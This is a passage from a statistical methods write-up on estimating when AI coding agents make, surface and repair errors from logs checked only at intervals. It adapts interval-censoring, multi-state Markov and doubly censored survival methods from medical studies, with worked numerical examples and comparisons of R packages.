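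All four forms also assume that each run has a definite onset. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested a similar assumption on 47 failed coding runs. They restarted the agent from different steps of each run, an average of 331 times per run, to see how its chance of success changed, and recorded an interval containing the largest drop. In some runs, no single drop accounted for half of the total loss, so the chance of success declined over several steps.

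An analyst could use these intervals in Turnbull's estimator, but they mark when the chance of success fell most, which may not be when the state first became wrong. The sample also contains only failed runs, all from 21 tasks that the agent sometimes solved, so it can't show how often agents go wrong in general.

### Confidence intervals and slow convergence

If the error rate is constant, a 95% confidence interval contains every $\varepsilon$ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. For the 100 runs with one check, the interval is 0.036 to 0.067, which includes the estimates from placing every onset at step 1 or step 10. With 10,000 runs and the same share wrong, it would be 0.048 to 0.051 and exclude both estimates. These intervals don't account for the possibility that the error rate isn't constant.

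Nonparametric confidence intervals are also simple to compute if every run follows the same check schedule. In the three-check example, the estimate of $F(20)$ is the share of runs found wrong by then, 50 out of 100. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.40 to 0.60.

When runs have different schedules, Turnbull's method calculates standard errors from the curvature of the log-likelihood. For the original five runs, the estimate $F(6) = 0.5$ has a standard error of 0.35, so the usual 95% confidence interval extends below 0 and above 1. Only runs 2 and 4 determine that estimate, because only their intervals end at step 6 or begin just after it.

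The same problem makes the nonparametric estimate converge slowly as the number of runs $n$ grows. If checks can happen at any point in continuous time, only runs checked close to time $t$ provide much information about $F(t)$. *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021) gives convergence rates of $n^{1/3}$ or $(n \log n)^{1/3}$, rather than the usual $n^{1/2}$. At the $n^{1/3}$ rate, halving the error takes eight times as many runs instead of four.

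Estimation is easier because agent steps are whole numbers. Groeneboom shows for incubation times that the usual $n^{1/2}$ rate returns when the set of possible times is fixed and finite, and Turnbull had noted in 1976 that standard theory applies in that case. But with hundreds of possible steps in a log and only a few checks near each one, estimates will probably behave more as they do in continuous time until the sample is very large.

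Slow convergence also affects the *bootstrap*, a common way to get confidence intervals by resampling the runs and refitting the curve many times. *A unified nonparametric fiducial approach to interval-censored data* (Cui, Hannig and Kosorok, 2021) cites earlier work showing that bootstrapping from the nonparametric estimate can give invalid confidence intervals here, even with large samples. Drawing smaller subsamples fixes this but makes the confidence intervals too wide.

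Their own method assigns each run a random number between 0 and 1 to represent its place in the order of onsets. The numbers must be consistent with the checks, so if run 1 failed a check by step 4 and run 3 was still correct then, run 1 must get the lower number. Each set of numbers limits how high or low $F$ can be at each step, and many sets together give a confidence interval. In their simulations, these intervals kept their stated coverage where most existing methods had problems, and were the shortest of those tested.

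A biased but stable estimate can be closer to the truth than the nonparametric curve. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* cites a 2004 comparison in which midpoint imputation had the smallest mean squared error at most time points. Midpoint imputation is less reliable for comparing groups. Cui and colleagues cite simulations in which tests based on midpoints didn't keep their stated false positive rate, so an analyst comparing two agents this way could too often find a difference that isn't there.

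## Estimating both rates when the state is known only at checks

Turnbull's method works for the first error in a run, as long as the error lasts until a check finds it. Agents often repair an error before the next check. A run that passes two checks in a row may therefore have gone wrong and recovered in between, and a run that fails both may have had two separate errors. The log shows whether the run was "correct" or "in error" at each check, but not how many errors and repairs occurred between checks.

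We can still estimate $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ from such a log if both rates stay constant. The two-state model predicts how often the result changes between consecutive checks, so we can look for the pair of rates that makes its predictions match the data.

### From one step to several

Let $a_w$ be the probability that a run that is correct now will be in error $w$ steps later. This can happen in two ways. Either the run was already in error one step earlier and didn't recover, or it was still correct and then went wrong:

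$$a_w = a_{w-1}(1-\rho) + (1-a_{w-1})\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon-\rho)\,a_{w-1}.$$

Since $a_0 = 0$, this builds up a geometric series, $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the powers of $1-\varepsilon-\rho$ from 0 to $w-1$. The same argument works for $b_w$, the probability that a run in error now will be correct $w$ steps later. The two sums are

$$a_w = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\rho}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon-\rho)^w\right], \qquad b_w = \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon+\rho}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon-\rho)^w\right].$$

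The fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\rho)$ is the long-run share of steps spent in error. When $\varepsilon+\rho<1$, the bracket rises towards 1 as $w$ grows, because the state at one check becomes less useful for predicting the state at the next.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\rho = 0.20$ and a check follows every fifth step. Then $(1-0.25)^5 \approx 0.237$, so $a_5 = 0.2 \times 0.763 \approx 0.153$ and $b_5 = 0.8 \times 0.763 \approx 0.610$. An analyst who divides these switch frequencies by five gets rates of 0.031 and 0.122, both 39% too low. Wider gaps make the bias worse:

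| Steps between checks | Correct to error | Error to correct | Naive $\hat\varepsilon$ | Naive $\hat\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.350 | 0.044 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.153 | 0.610 | 0.031 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.189 | 0.755 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 0.199 | 0.797 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Both naive rates shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays correct. In every row, they give the correct share of steps spent in error, 20%. Comparing the predicted share of failed checks with the observed share would therefore not reveal the bias.

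To recover the true rates, we add the two formulas, which gives $a_w + b_w = 1-(1-\varepsilon-\rho)^w$. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the observed frequencies, we get

$$\hat\varepsilon+\hat\rho = 1-(1-a-b)^{1/w}, \qquad \hat\varepsilon = \frac{a}{a+b}\,(\hat\varepsilon+\hat\rho), \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{b}{a+b}\,(\hat\varepsilon+\hat\rho).$$

In the example, $1-a-b \approx 0.237$ and its fifth root is 0.75, so the rates add up to 0.25. A fifth of that is $\hat\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the rest is $\hat\rho = 0.20$.

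### Where the missing errors go

In the long run, of 2,500 five-step gaps from runs with these rates, 2,000 begin with a correct state and 500 with an error. Across all the gaps, the agents spend 10,000 steps at risk of error and make 500 errors, but only 305 of the 2,000 gaps that began correct end with a failed check.

Of the 195 missing errors, about 164 began and ended between two checks. The other 31 or so were present at a check, but the check before it had also failed. The agent had repaired one error and made another between the two checks, so the two look like a single long error in the log. Repairs are missed in the same way, so the analyst also sees only 305 of the 500 recoveries.

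Checks are more likely to find long errors than short ones, which statisticians call *length bias*. An error that lasts one step has a one-in-five chance of being present at a check, while an error that lasts five steps or more is always present at one. In the example, errors last 5 steps on average, but those that at least one check finds last 6.6 steps and those that every check misses last only 1.8. The bias is larger for a reviewer who looks at each run at one random point, since the errors found this way last 9 steps on average. Length bias affects more than the rate estimates, because someone who studies only the errors found at checks will see too many long errors and too few that the agent fixes quickly.

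### Unequal gaps and more states

Real logs rarely have equal gaps, and for those we need a likelihood. We first put the one-step probabilities in a matrix, with a row for the current state and a column for the next (correct first, then error):

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\varepsilon & \varepsilon \\ \rho & 1-\rho \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $P$ by itself adds up the probabilities of every path through the intermediate states, so the $w$-step probabilities are the entries of $P^w$. For two states, they match the formulas above.

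Suppose a run starts correct, passes a check after step 5, fails one after step 8 and passes another after step 18. The gaps are 5, 3 and 10 steps. With C for correct and E for error, the run contributes

$$(P^5)_{CC} \times (P^3)_{CE} \times (P^{10})_{EC} \approx 0.847 \times 0.116 \times 0.755 \approx 0.074$$

at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.20$. We can multiply the terms because of the *Markov assumption*, which is that a run's future depends only on its current state. Multiplying across runs gives the full likelihood, and a computer can search for the rates that make it largest. If every gap has the same length and the two switch frequencies add up to less than 1, the answer is the same as from the inversion formula.

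The rates can also differ between stages of a run. If they change after step 10, the matrix for a gap from step 8 to step 13 is $P_1^2 P_2^3$, with two steps at the early rates and three at the later ones.

We could add more states by using a larger matrix. One example is the irreversible failure state from Wang and colleagues' model, which a run can enter only from an error. We write $f$ for the probability per step that a run in error enters it. A correct run therefore needs at least two steps to fail, and it fails in exactly two with probability $\varepsilon f$. If one check shows a correct run and the next shows a failed one, the matrix power accounts for the unseen error between them.

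The end of a run may also be evidence about its state, for instance if agents are more likely to give up when something is wrong. The log records the step at which the run stopped but not the state just before it. The likelihood therefore sums over both possible states, multiplying the probability of each by the chance of stopping from it. Medical studies handle deaths between visits in the same way. Logs that record the exact steps of surfacing and repair need different likelihood terms.

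Medical models usually treat time as continuous. They replace the one-step probabilities with *transition intensities*, which are rates per unit of time, and collect them in a matrix $Q$ whose rows add up to zero. The probabilities over a gap of length $t$ are then the entries of the matrix exponential

$$P(t) = e^{tQ} = I + tQ + \frac{(tQ)^2}{2!} + \frac{(tQ)^3}{3!} + \cdots,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Jackson (2011), in *Multi-State Models for Panel Data*, credits Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1985) and Kay (1986) with first describing the Markov model for such data. Kalbfleisch and Lawless also worked out the derivatives of the likelihood, which some search algorithms use.

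Continuous-time software returns intensities, from which an analyst can calculate $P(1)$ to get the per-step probabilities $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$. In the example, the intensities are 0.058 and 0.230 per step. Both are higher than the probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20 because a continuous-time model allows an error to begin and end within a single step.

### When no pair of rates fits

The inversion takes a root of $1-a-b$, so it can break down when the two switch frequencies add up to more than 1. In continuous time, no pair of rates can produce such a sum. In discrete time, the formulas can have a solution only if the number of steps between checks is odd. With five steps between checks and both frequencies at 0.55, for example, they give $\varepsilon = \rho \approx 0.82$, but these rates describe an agent that switches between correct and wrong on most steps.

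Chance is one possible reason for an observed sum above 1. With ten-step gaps, the true frequencies in the example add up to 0.94. With 200 gaps that begin correct and 50 that begin in error, the observed sum will exceed 1 in about one in five batches, even though the model is true.

The checks may also change what the agent does. Suppose the agent responds to each failed check by repairing errors at a rate of 0.60 per step until the next check. With five-step gaps, 92% of failed checks are followed by a passed one, while the frequency of new errors stays at 0.153. These two frequencies sum to 1.07, and no single pair of error and recovery rates can produce them, even in a model that counts time in whole steps. The analyst can estimate a separate recovery rate after failed checks, or avoid the problem by testing saved states after the run ends.

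Unreliable checks push the sum of the two switch frequencies towards 1. If an agent never makes a mistake but a flaky test fails at random 5% of the time, the frequency is 0.05 for switches from pass to fail and 0.95 for switches from fail to pass. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that the agent makes errors and repairs nearly all of them. *The Incidence and Differential Seasonal Patterns of Plasmodium vivax Primary Infections*, a study of malaria in children in Papua New Guinea, treats a negative test between two positive ones as a missed infection, at least for *P. falciparum*. Doing the same with agent checks would remove some false passes, but it would also remove any real repair that was soon followed by a new error.

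Malaria researchers often face this problem because people acquire and clear infections repeatedly, but surveys test them only occasionally. Castro, Maheu-Giroux and colleagues (2016) report in *Malaria Incidence Rates from Time Series of 2-Wave Panel Surveys* that in many malaria surveys, most pairs of survey rounds have switch frequencies that add up to more than 1. In one of their comparisons from Dar es Salaam, 45 of 326 uninfected people had an infection about 42 weeks later, and 155 of 176 infected people had none. These frequencies, 0.138 and 0.881, add up to 1.019. An excess this small could be due to chance, but chance alone shouldn't put most comparisons above 1.

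Their solution assumes two groups of people with different infection and recovery rates. This can produce a sum above 1 if the mix of groups differs between people who were and weren't infected at the first survey. But if every run had settled into its own steady pattern, with errors that tend to persist, differences between runs would only make successive results more alike and push the sum below 1. For agents, a sum well above 1 therefore suggests that something changed at or after the first check.

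The two-group model also has more unknowns than the data can determine. For frequencies of 0.3 and 0.8 over 40 weeks, Castro and colleagues calculated infection rates from 0.0175 to 0.0381 per week, depending on how they divided people between the groups. They narrowed the range to 0.0175–0.0204 by rejecting the most extreme split as implausible. An analyst of agent logs would need similar outside knowledge, such as which tasks are hard.

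The estimated rates can be wrong even when the sum is below 1. *Estimation des taux d'incidence et de guérison parasitologiques de Plasmodium falciparum* (Trape, 1993) applied the inversion formula to schoolchildren in a Congolese village. The average *P. falciparum* infection seemed to last 51 days when blood samples were taken about eight days apart, but 233 days when they were taken four months apart. The formula already corrects for the length of the gap, so the two estimates should be similar if the rates are constant.

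Trape concluded that four months was too long, because by then a child's result no longer depended on the previous one. At the rates from the eight-day samples, $1-a-b$ should have fallen to about 0.0001. The four-month samples gave 0.13, but they started with only 36 uninfected and 117 infected children, so the standard error was about 0.09. The 0.13 may have been noise, and it made the formula's estimate of the rate much too low. For two other malaria parasites, the frequencies at four months added up to more than 1, so the formula gave no answer.

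Comparing estimates from short and long gaps between checks is also a useful test for agent logs. With a single set of checks, an analyst can fit the model once to all of them and once to every second or third one.

### Tools that allow a repair, and tools that don't

The most suitable existing tool for these data is *msm*, Jackson's R package. It accepts any number of states and any pattern of transitions, including a return to the correct state. For agent logs, the input would be a table with one row per check, giving the run, the step and the state. The analyst also supplies a matrix that marks which transitions can happen directly.

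The main example in Jackson's paper includes recovery. Doctors examined 614 heart transplant patients about once a year for a disease of the arteries. In 46 cases a patient went from mild disease to none between visits, and in 4 cases from severe disease to none. The model has no direct transition from severe disease to none, so under the model those four cases passed through mild disease between visits. The estimated recovery rate from mild disease was 0.23 per year, compared with 0.34 for progression to severe disease.

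Jackson warns that this model isn't strictly realistic in medical terms. The package can also fit *hidden Markov models*, in which a test sometimes gives the wrong state. With enough data, an analyst with unreliable checks could use one to estimate how often the checks are wrong, along with the error and recovery rates.

The search for the best rates needs a starting point. *Multi-State Markov and Hidden Markov Models in Continuous Time* (Jackson, 2024), the manual for the package, describes a function that provides one by assuming that every change happened exactly at a check. With the five-step gaps from the example, it would return the naive estimates, 0.031 and 0.122. These are good enough to start the search, but an analyst shouldn't report them as results. Repeating the search from several starting points also helps, because a single search can stop at rates that are better than nearby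 ones but not the best overall.

Other packages and newer estimators are more flexible about how the rates change over time, but they don't allow a return to the correct state. The R package *SmoothHazard*, which Spreafico and colleagues compared with *msm*, fits only the illness-death model, in which patients never recover. Two recent methods leave the shape of the rates free:

| Method | Return to correct state | How rates can change over time |
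|---|---|---|
| *msm* | Yes | Constant, or constant within chosen stretches |
| *SmoothHazard* | No | Weibull or smooth curves |
| Gu and colleagues | No | Any shape; also includes covariates and random effects |
| Gomon and Putter | No | Any shape |

*Non-parametric estimation of transition intensities in interval censored Markov multi-state models* (Gomon and Putter, 2024) excludes loops, meaning any path back to an earlier state. With loops, the checks don't show how many times a run visited each state between them, and an estimator that makes no assumption about the rates can't infer the number. Suppose every run is checked only after steps 5 and 10. A very high error rate at step 7 followed by a very high repair rate at step 8 could fit the results as well as no errors. Assuming constant rates rules this out, because the same rates would have to apply at every other step.

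The problem is less severe for agents than for patients because agent runs move in whole steps. If some runs are checked both just before and just after step 7, those checks give direct estimates of both rates at that step. But this would take many such pairs of checks at every step of interest. Adding a separate state for "correct after one repair" would remove the loop, but it wouldn't help much, because a passed check looks the same whether or not the run went wrong earlier.

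*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Semiparametric Regression Models with Interval-Censored Multi-State Data* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) adds two features that would be useful for agent logs. Covariates, such as context length, can raise or lower each rate by a constant factor. *Random effects* let each patient (or run) have a generally higher or lower risk because of unmeasured factors, such as task difficulty. The method is *semiparametric* because the covariates' effects follow a formula, while the underlying rates can take any shape over time. An EM algorithm fits both parts by accounting for every possible path between examinations.

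They compared this method with *msm* on 10,000 simulated datasets for each sample size. With 1,600 subjects, estimates of a covariate effect of 0.5 on the first transition had a median bias of 0.002 with their method and −0.096 with *msm*. The 95% confidence intervals from *msm* contained the true value only 85% of the time, and this coverage fell as the sample size grew because the intervals narrowed while the bias remained.

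Much of the bias in those results probably arose because Gu and colleagues gave the simulated subjects different underlying risks but fitted an *msm* model with no random effects to account for them. The results therefore don't show that *msm* fails whenever rates vary over time. Pooling agent runs on easy and hard tasks could cause the same problem, so an analyst who uses *msm* should at least include task type as a covariate.

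Besides ruling out repairs, the semiparametric method assumes that examinations are routinely scheduled and that subjects don't drop out for reasons related to their hidden state. The proof that it converges to the right answer also requires some subjects to start in every state from which a transition is possible, but agent runs normally all start correct. Gomon and Putter simulated the medical equivalent, in which everyone starts healthy, and found that the method's estimates of the early death rate among ill patients depended on the algorithm's starting values. Their own estimator didn't have that problem, but its early estimates were very unstable because so few patients were ill at that point. When the rates were constant, the constant-rate model in *msm* did best.

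For logs that include repairs, *msm* with constant or piecewise-constant rates is therefore the practical choice. The newer methods are better suited to questions about errors that agents don't repair, such as whether a longer context makes an irreversible failure more likely.

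## Estimating recovery when surfacing and repair are logged but onset is not

Many agent logs record when an error surfaced and when it was repaired, but not its onset. An error message or a failed test gives the surfacing step $R$, and a later step $C$ shows the repair. These two steps are enough to estimate the recovery rate from surfacing, which is the number of repairs divided by the number of steps spent in the surfaced phase. The recovery rate from onset, the error rate and the surfacing rate all depend on the unknown onset step. Guessing that step distorts all three, so it is better to consider every possible onset, weighting each by how well it fits the log.

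### Summing over the possible onsets

Suppose a run passed a check after step $L$, and consider one possible onset, step $t$. The agent worked correctly for $t-L-1$ steps and then went wrong, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{t-L-1}\varepsilon$. The error stayed hidden for $R-t$ steps and surfaced at step $R$, with probability $(1-\sigma)^{R-t}\sigma$. The agent then failed to repair it for $C-R-1$ steps and succeeded at step $C$, with probability $(1-\rho)^{C-R-1}\rho$, where $\rho$ counts from surfacing. Since we don't know $t$, we add up the products:

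$$\sum_{t=L+1}^{R} (1-\varepsilon)^{t-L-1}\varepsilon \;\times\; (1-\sigma)^{R-t}\sigma \;\times\; (1-\rho)^{C-R-1}\rho .$$

When $t = R$, the error surfaces in the step where it begins. The formula assumes no silent repairs, so a hidden error can only stay hidden or surface.

The relative sizes of the terms give the probability of each onset. Moving the onset one step later multiplies the term by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\sigma)$. For a run with $L = 10$, $R = 20$ and $C = 25$, and an error rate of 0.02, the results are:

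| Surfacing rate $\sigma$ | Onset at step 11 | Onset at step 20 | Expected onset | Expected steps from onset to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3% | 21% | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 11% | 15.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 10% | 15.5 | 9.5 |

If errors surface quickly, one that began at step 11 would probably have surfaced before step 20, so a late onset is more likely. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the weights on the possible onset steps are nearly even. The midpoint, 15.5, is exactly right only when the error rate and surfacing rate are equal.

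The last column describes one run, and the passed check limits its error to 14 steps at most. For errors in general, the mean time from onset to repair is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - 1\right) + \frac{1}{\rho},$$

where the $-1$ allows for surfacing in the onset step. With $\rho = 0.20$, this is 9 steps if $\sigma = 0.20$ and 24 steps if $\sigma = 0.05$. The corresponding recovery rates from onset are about 0.11 and 0.04.

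### Fitting all the runs together

Multiplying the sums across runs gives the likelihood for the whole batch. The steps up to $L$ also count, because a run that is still correct after step $L$ contributes $(1-\varepsilon)^L$. The repair factor doesn't depend on $t$, so we can estimate $\rho$ separately.

The EM algorithm, which also fits Turnbull's estimator, finds the other two rates. Each round calculates the expected onset in every run under the current rates and then counts as if the log had recorded it:

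$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{expected steps begun in the correct state}}, \qquad \hat\sigma = \frac{\text{surfacings}}{\text{expected steps at which an error could surface}} .$$

Suppose a batch contains 40 runs with the dates above and 60 runs that a final test shows to be correct after step 30. With starting values of $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.20$, each of the 40 runs has an expected 17.07 steps at risk of error and 3.93 steps at which the error could surface. Both counts include the onset step. The first round gives $40/(40 \times 17.07 + 60 \times 30) \approx 0.016$ for the error rate and $40/(40 \times 3.93) \approx 0.25$ for the surfacing rate. Further rounds refine both values.

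A Bayesian version draws a random onset for each run from the current weights instead of using the expected onset. It then draws new rates given those onsets, and repeats both steps thousands of times. Averaging $C - T$ over the draws gives the mean time from onset to repair, and the spread of the draws measures the uncertainty.

With many runs, summing over the possible onsets is often faster than sampling each one. Blake, Birrell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* to estimate how long people test positive for the coronavirus. Their data came from a British survey that tested people at scheduled visits, whether or not they felt ill. For each of 4,800 detected infections, they added up the probabilities of every possible first day, so the number of unknowns didn't grow with the number of infections.

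### Why the error rate and the surfacing rate can trade places

The sum over onsets has a simple closed form. With $n = R - L$ steps between the passed check and surfacing, and leaving out the repair factor, it equals

$$\varepsilon\sigma\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n - (1-\sigma)^n}{\sigma - \varepsilon}$$

when the two rates differ. Swapping $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ leaves this unchanged. For $n = 10$, rates of 0.02 and 0.20 give 0.0158 in either order. An agent that rarely makes mistakes and notices them quickly therefore produces the same surfacing dates as one that often makes mistakes and notices them slowly.

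The two agents are very different in practice. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.20$, errors stay hidden for 4 steps on average; with the values swapped, they stay hidden for 49. If $\rho$ is 0.20, the mean time from onset to repair is 9 steps for one agent and 54 for the other. We can't tell which agent we have by collecting more logs of the same kind, and EM will converge to whichever answer is closer to its starting values.

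Given the annotation studies, it isn't safe to assume that errors surface faster than they occur. Zhao and colleagues found that the median decisive error in failed runs came at step 7. A constant error rate with that median would be about 0.09 per step, close to the surfacing rate that a ten-step delay would suggest. Using only failed runs overestimates the error rate, but the two rates could still be similar for a weak agent on hard tasks.

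Checking runs that still look normal can show which rate is $\varepsilon$ and which is $\sigma$. After ten steps with no sign of trouble, 93% of runs would pass a check if $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.20$, but only 12% would if the values were swapped. A few scheduled checks would be enough to tell these two agents apart. Closer rates take more checks to distinguish, but swapping them also changes the answer less.

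### Runs that end without surfacing

A run that ends with no visible error may be correct or may contain a hidden error. For a run that ends $n$ steps after its last passed check, the probability of a hidden error that hasn't surfaced is

$$H_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (1-\varepsilon)^{j-1}\varepsilon\,(1-\sigma)^{n-j+1} .$$

The probability that the run is still correct is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Without a final test, the log can't separate these cases, so the likelihood includes their sum:

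| What happens after the last passed check | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| No sign of an error, no final test | $(1-\varepsilon)^n + H_n$ |
| No sign of an error, final test passes | $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ |
| No sign of an error, final test fails | $H_n$ |

In a run with 20 such steps, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.20$, the chance of finishing correct is 0.668 and the chance of finishing with a hidden error is 0.058, so about 8% of these quiet runs are wrong. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the share is 23%. The final test lets us tell which value is $\varepsilon$ and which is $\sigma$. Adding untested runs to the likelihood doesn't help with this, because the total $(1-\varepsilon)^n + H_n$ also stays the same when we swap the two values.

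These calculations assume that runs end for reasons unrelated to the error, such as a step limit. If agents with a hidden error were three times as likely to stop at any given step, the 8% would rise to about 20%.

Medical statisticians call this problem death before diagnosis. In the illness-death model, a person moves from healthy to ill to dead, or dies without falling ill. Bercu and colleagues write the likelihood for someone who dies undiagnosed as the sum of two terms, one for dying without the illness and one for falling ill first. The illness term integrates over every possible date of illness since the last healthy visit. If we treat surfacing as death and rule out a direct move from correct to surfaced, only the illness term remains, and it is the continuous-time version of the sum over onsets.

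Methods for this model differ in how they handle people whose illness status at death is unknown. Spreafico and colleagues trace the work back to a nonparametric estimator that Frydman published in 1995. According to *Comparison with known results*, a guide to the R package *icmstate*, this estimator requires exact death times and knowledge of whether each person fell ill before dying. For agents, a reliable final test on every run would provide the equivalent information. Frydman and Szarek extended the estimator to people with unknown status in 2009. Joly, Commenges and colleagues had proposed a method in 2002 that estimates smooth rates when doctors observe the illness only at visits. The package that Touraine, Gerds and Joly (2017) describe in *SmoothHazard* does not allow recovery, so it suits the path from correct to hidden to surfaced better than a whole run with repairs.

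Fitting the full model instead of using midpoint dates isn't always worth the trouble. In simulations by Bercu and colleagues with high event rates and visits every two and a half years, the mean squared error of the predicted illness probabilities was 0.001 with the full model and 0.006 with midpoint dates. With visits every four and a half years, the error with midpoint dates rose to 0.01. But in their real data on 1,979 older people, where illness was less common, both methods selected the same risk factors and gave similar estimates.

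The gap between the last check and the end of follow-up gives a quick indication of the risk of missed errors. *Fitting a shared frailty illness-death model to left-truncated semi-competing risks data* reports that 90% of people who died without a dementia diagnosis had seen a doctor in the 60 days before death, and concludes that missed diagnoses were not a major concern. That is reassuring only if the doctors would have noticed dementia at those visits. Similarly, a recent check of an agent's work may miss errors if it covers only part of the task.

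Final tests can also give wrong results. If a test catches 80% of hidden errors and never fails a correct run, a pass contributes $(1-\varepsilon)^n + 0.2H_n$. In the 20-step example, about 1.7% of the runs that pass would still contain a hidden error. *Semiparametric Analysis of Interval-Censored Data Subject to Inaccurate Diagnoses* (2026) combines error-prone diagnoses with death in one model and fits it by EM. The model assumes that repeated diagnoses are independent given the person's true state. Running the same test twice on an agent's files would violate this assumption, because a test that misses an error once will usually miss it again.

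### Silent repairs

Hidden errors that disappear before they surface are a harder problem. Suppose the true error rate is 2%, and at each step a hidden error has a 20% chance of surfacing and a 10% chance of being silently repaired. A third of errors then never surface. A model with no silent repair can reproduce the distribution of surfacing steps exactly with an error rate of 1.3% and a surfacing rate of 30%. The estimated error rate would be a third too low despite the perfect fit.

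Final tests can distinguish the model with silent repair from the one without it, but doing so with reasonable confidence would take roughly 600 tests. Among runs that have been quiet for a long time, 4.7% would contain a hidden error under the model with silent repair, compared with 3.0% under the model without it.

Blake and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because tests four weeks apart miss most short infections, which can begin and end between two tests. When they estimated the number of infections with almost no outside information, their model produced a huge number of very short infections and a median duration of five days, which they considered implausible. The results became plausible when they used an existing estimate of total infections in England, equivalent to about 25,000 in their sample.

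The coronavirus study's estimates for infections lasting more than 50 days changed little with such assumptions, but its estimates for the first four weeks changed a lot. For short infections, it used data from a smaller study that tested people daily. Testing every saved state in a small random sample of agent runs would similarly provide the missing information about short errors.

### When both dates are uncertain

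Sometimes the log doesn't give the exact repair step either. If an error message appears at step 20 and the next passed check is after step 26, the repair could have happened at any step in between. Statisticians call a delay *doubly censored* when both its start and its end are uncertain. De Gruttola and Lagakos (1989), in *Analysis of Doubly-Censored Survival Data, with Application to AIDS*, developed a way to estimate the distribution of such delays without assuming its shape. McVittie's R package *doubcens* (2017) implements their algorithm for whole-number times, such as agent steps. *Analyzing doubly censored data with covariates, with application to AIDS* extends the method to delays that depend on other factors, which for an agent might include the type of task.

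When onset and repair are each known only to within a range of steps, the likelihood for the delay between them should sum over every possible pair of onset and repair steps. This adds a second sum over $C$ to the one over $t$. *How Should We Best Estimate the Mean Recency Duration*, a comparison of methods for dating HIV infections, notes that putting the range from the shortest to the longest possible delay into Turnbull's estimator uses the wrong likelihood. Suppose an onset falls in steps 11 to 20 and the repair in steps 24 to 26, so the delay is between 4 and 15 steps. Only one pair gives a delay of 4 (steps 20 and 24), but three pairs give a delay of 9. Turnbull's estimator would treat both delays as equally compatible with the log.

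Both dates can fall between the same two checks. Frydman, Gerds and colleagues developed an estimator for this situation in *Nonparametric estimation in an "illness-death" model*, using data on oral health. Their estimator also rules out recovery.

We also need to assume how likely the delay is to have begun at each point in its interval. Groeneboom points out that the data can't determine the distribution of incubation times without such an assumption. Researchers usually assume that every date in the interval is equally likely. In *Nonparametric Estimation for a Form of Doubly Censored Data*, Jewell, Malani and Vittinghoff (1992) also paid particular attention to what such data can determine.

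The uniform assumption works for short intervals but not for long ones. Take an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.03$. Before we consider when the error surfaced, an onset at the first step of a 10-step interval is 1.2 times as likely as one at the last step. In a 100-step interval, it is 7.4 times as likely, because the agent has probably gone wrong before the end. The uniform assumption ignores this and makes the hidden phase look too short:

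| Steps in the onset interval | Expected hidden delay, uniform assumption | Expected hidden delay, constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 27 | 41 |

The summed-onset likelihood avoids the problem by including $\varepsilon$, provided that the error rate really is roughly constant or piecewise constant.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with long exposure periods. Charniga and colleagues recommend a model that treats both event times as unknown and gives each a uniform prior, but they warn that this becomes inaccurate when the intervals are long, because the likely event times then depend on the course of the epidemic. If infections are rising quickly, for example, a person with a two-week exposure period probably caught the disease near the end of it.

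### Delays too long to appear in the data

A team that studies only repaired errors will miss the slow repairs. This problem, called right truncation, was extreme in the early AIDS data. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, studied people infected through blood transfusions. Nobody knew how many had been infected, because people entered the data only once they had developed AIDS. The method runs time backwards from the end of the study, which turns right truncation into late entry, something standard survival methods can handle.

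With a constant recovery rate, we can correct for truncation by dividing each run's likelihood by the probability that it would enter the data at all. Suppose the true rate is 0.10 from surfacing and every run ends ten steps after its error surfaces. The agent repairs about 65 of every 100 errors in time, and those repairs take 4.65 steps on average. Taking one over that average gives a recovery rate of 0.215, more than twice the true value. The corrected likelihood for a repair that took $w$ steps is

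$$\frac{(1-\rho)^{w-1}\rho}{1-(1-\rho)^{10}},$$

and maximizing it gives 0.10.

The correction gives a much less precise estimate than keeping the unfinished runs. With only the 65 repairs, the standard error is about 0.040. If the team also keeps the 35 runs without a repair, each contributes $(1-\rho)^{10}$ to the likelihood as a right-censored case, and the standard error falls to 0.012. Charniga and colleagues point out that discarding right-censored cases has the same effect as truncation.

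Truncation at surfacing works the same way. If the team saves a run only when an error surfaces within $n$ steps of the last check, the summed-onset likelihood has to be divided by $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n - H_n$. The divisor is about 0.27 for the earlier 20-step example with $\sigma = 0.20$, so nearly three quarters of the runs would be missing.

Charniga and colleagues advise following cases forward from the first event rather than backward from the second. For agents, this means sampling from all the runs a team launched, not from its error reports. Software can correct some of the bias afterwards. The R package *epidist* can handle both uncertain dates and truncation, while the older *coarseDataTools* handles only uncertain dates. But even the recommended model performed poorly in simulated epidemics with very rapid growth and long delays.

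### When older errors are harder to repair

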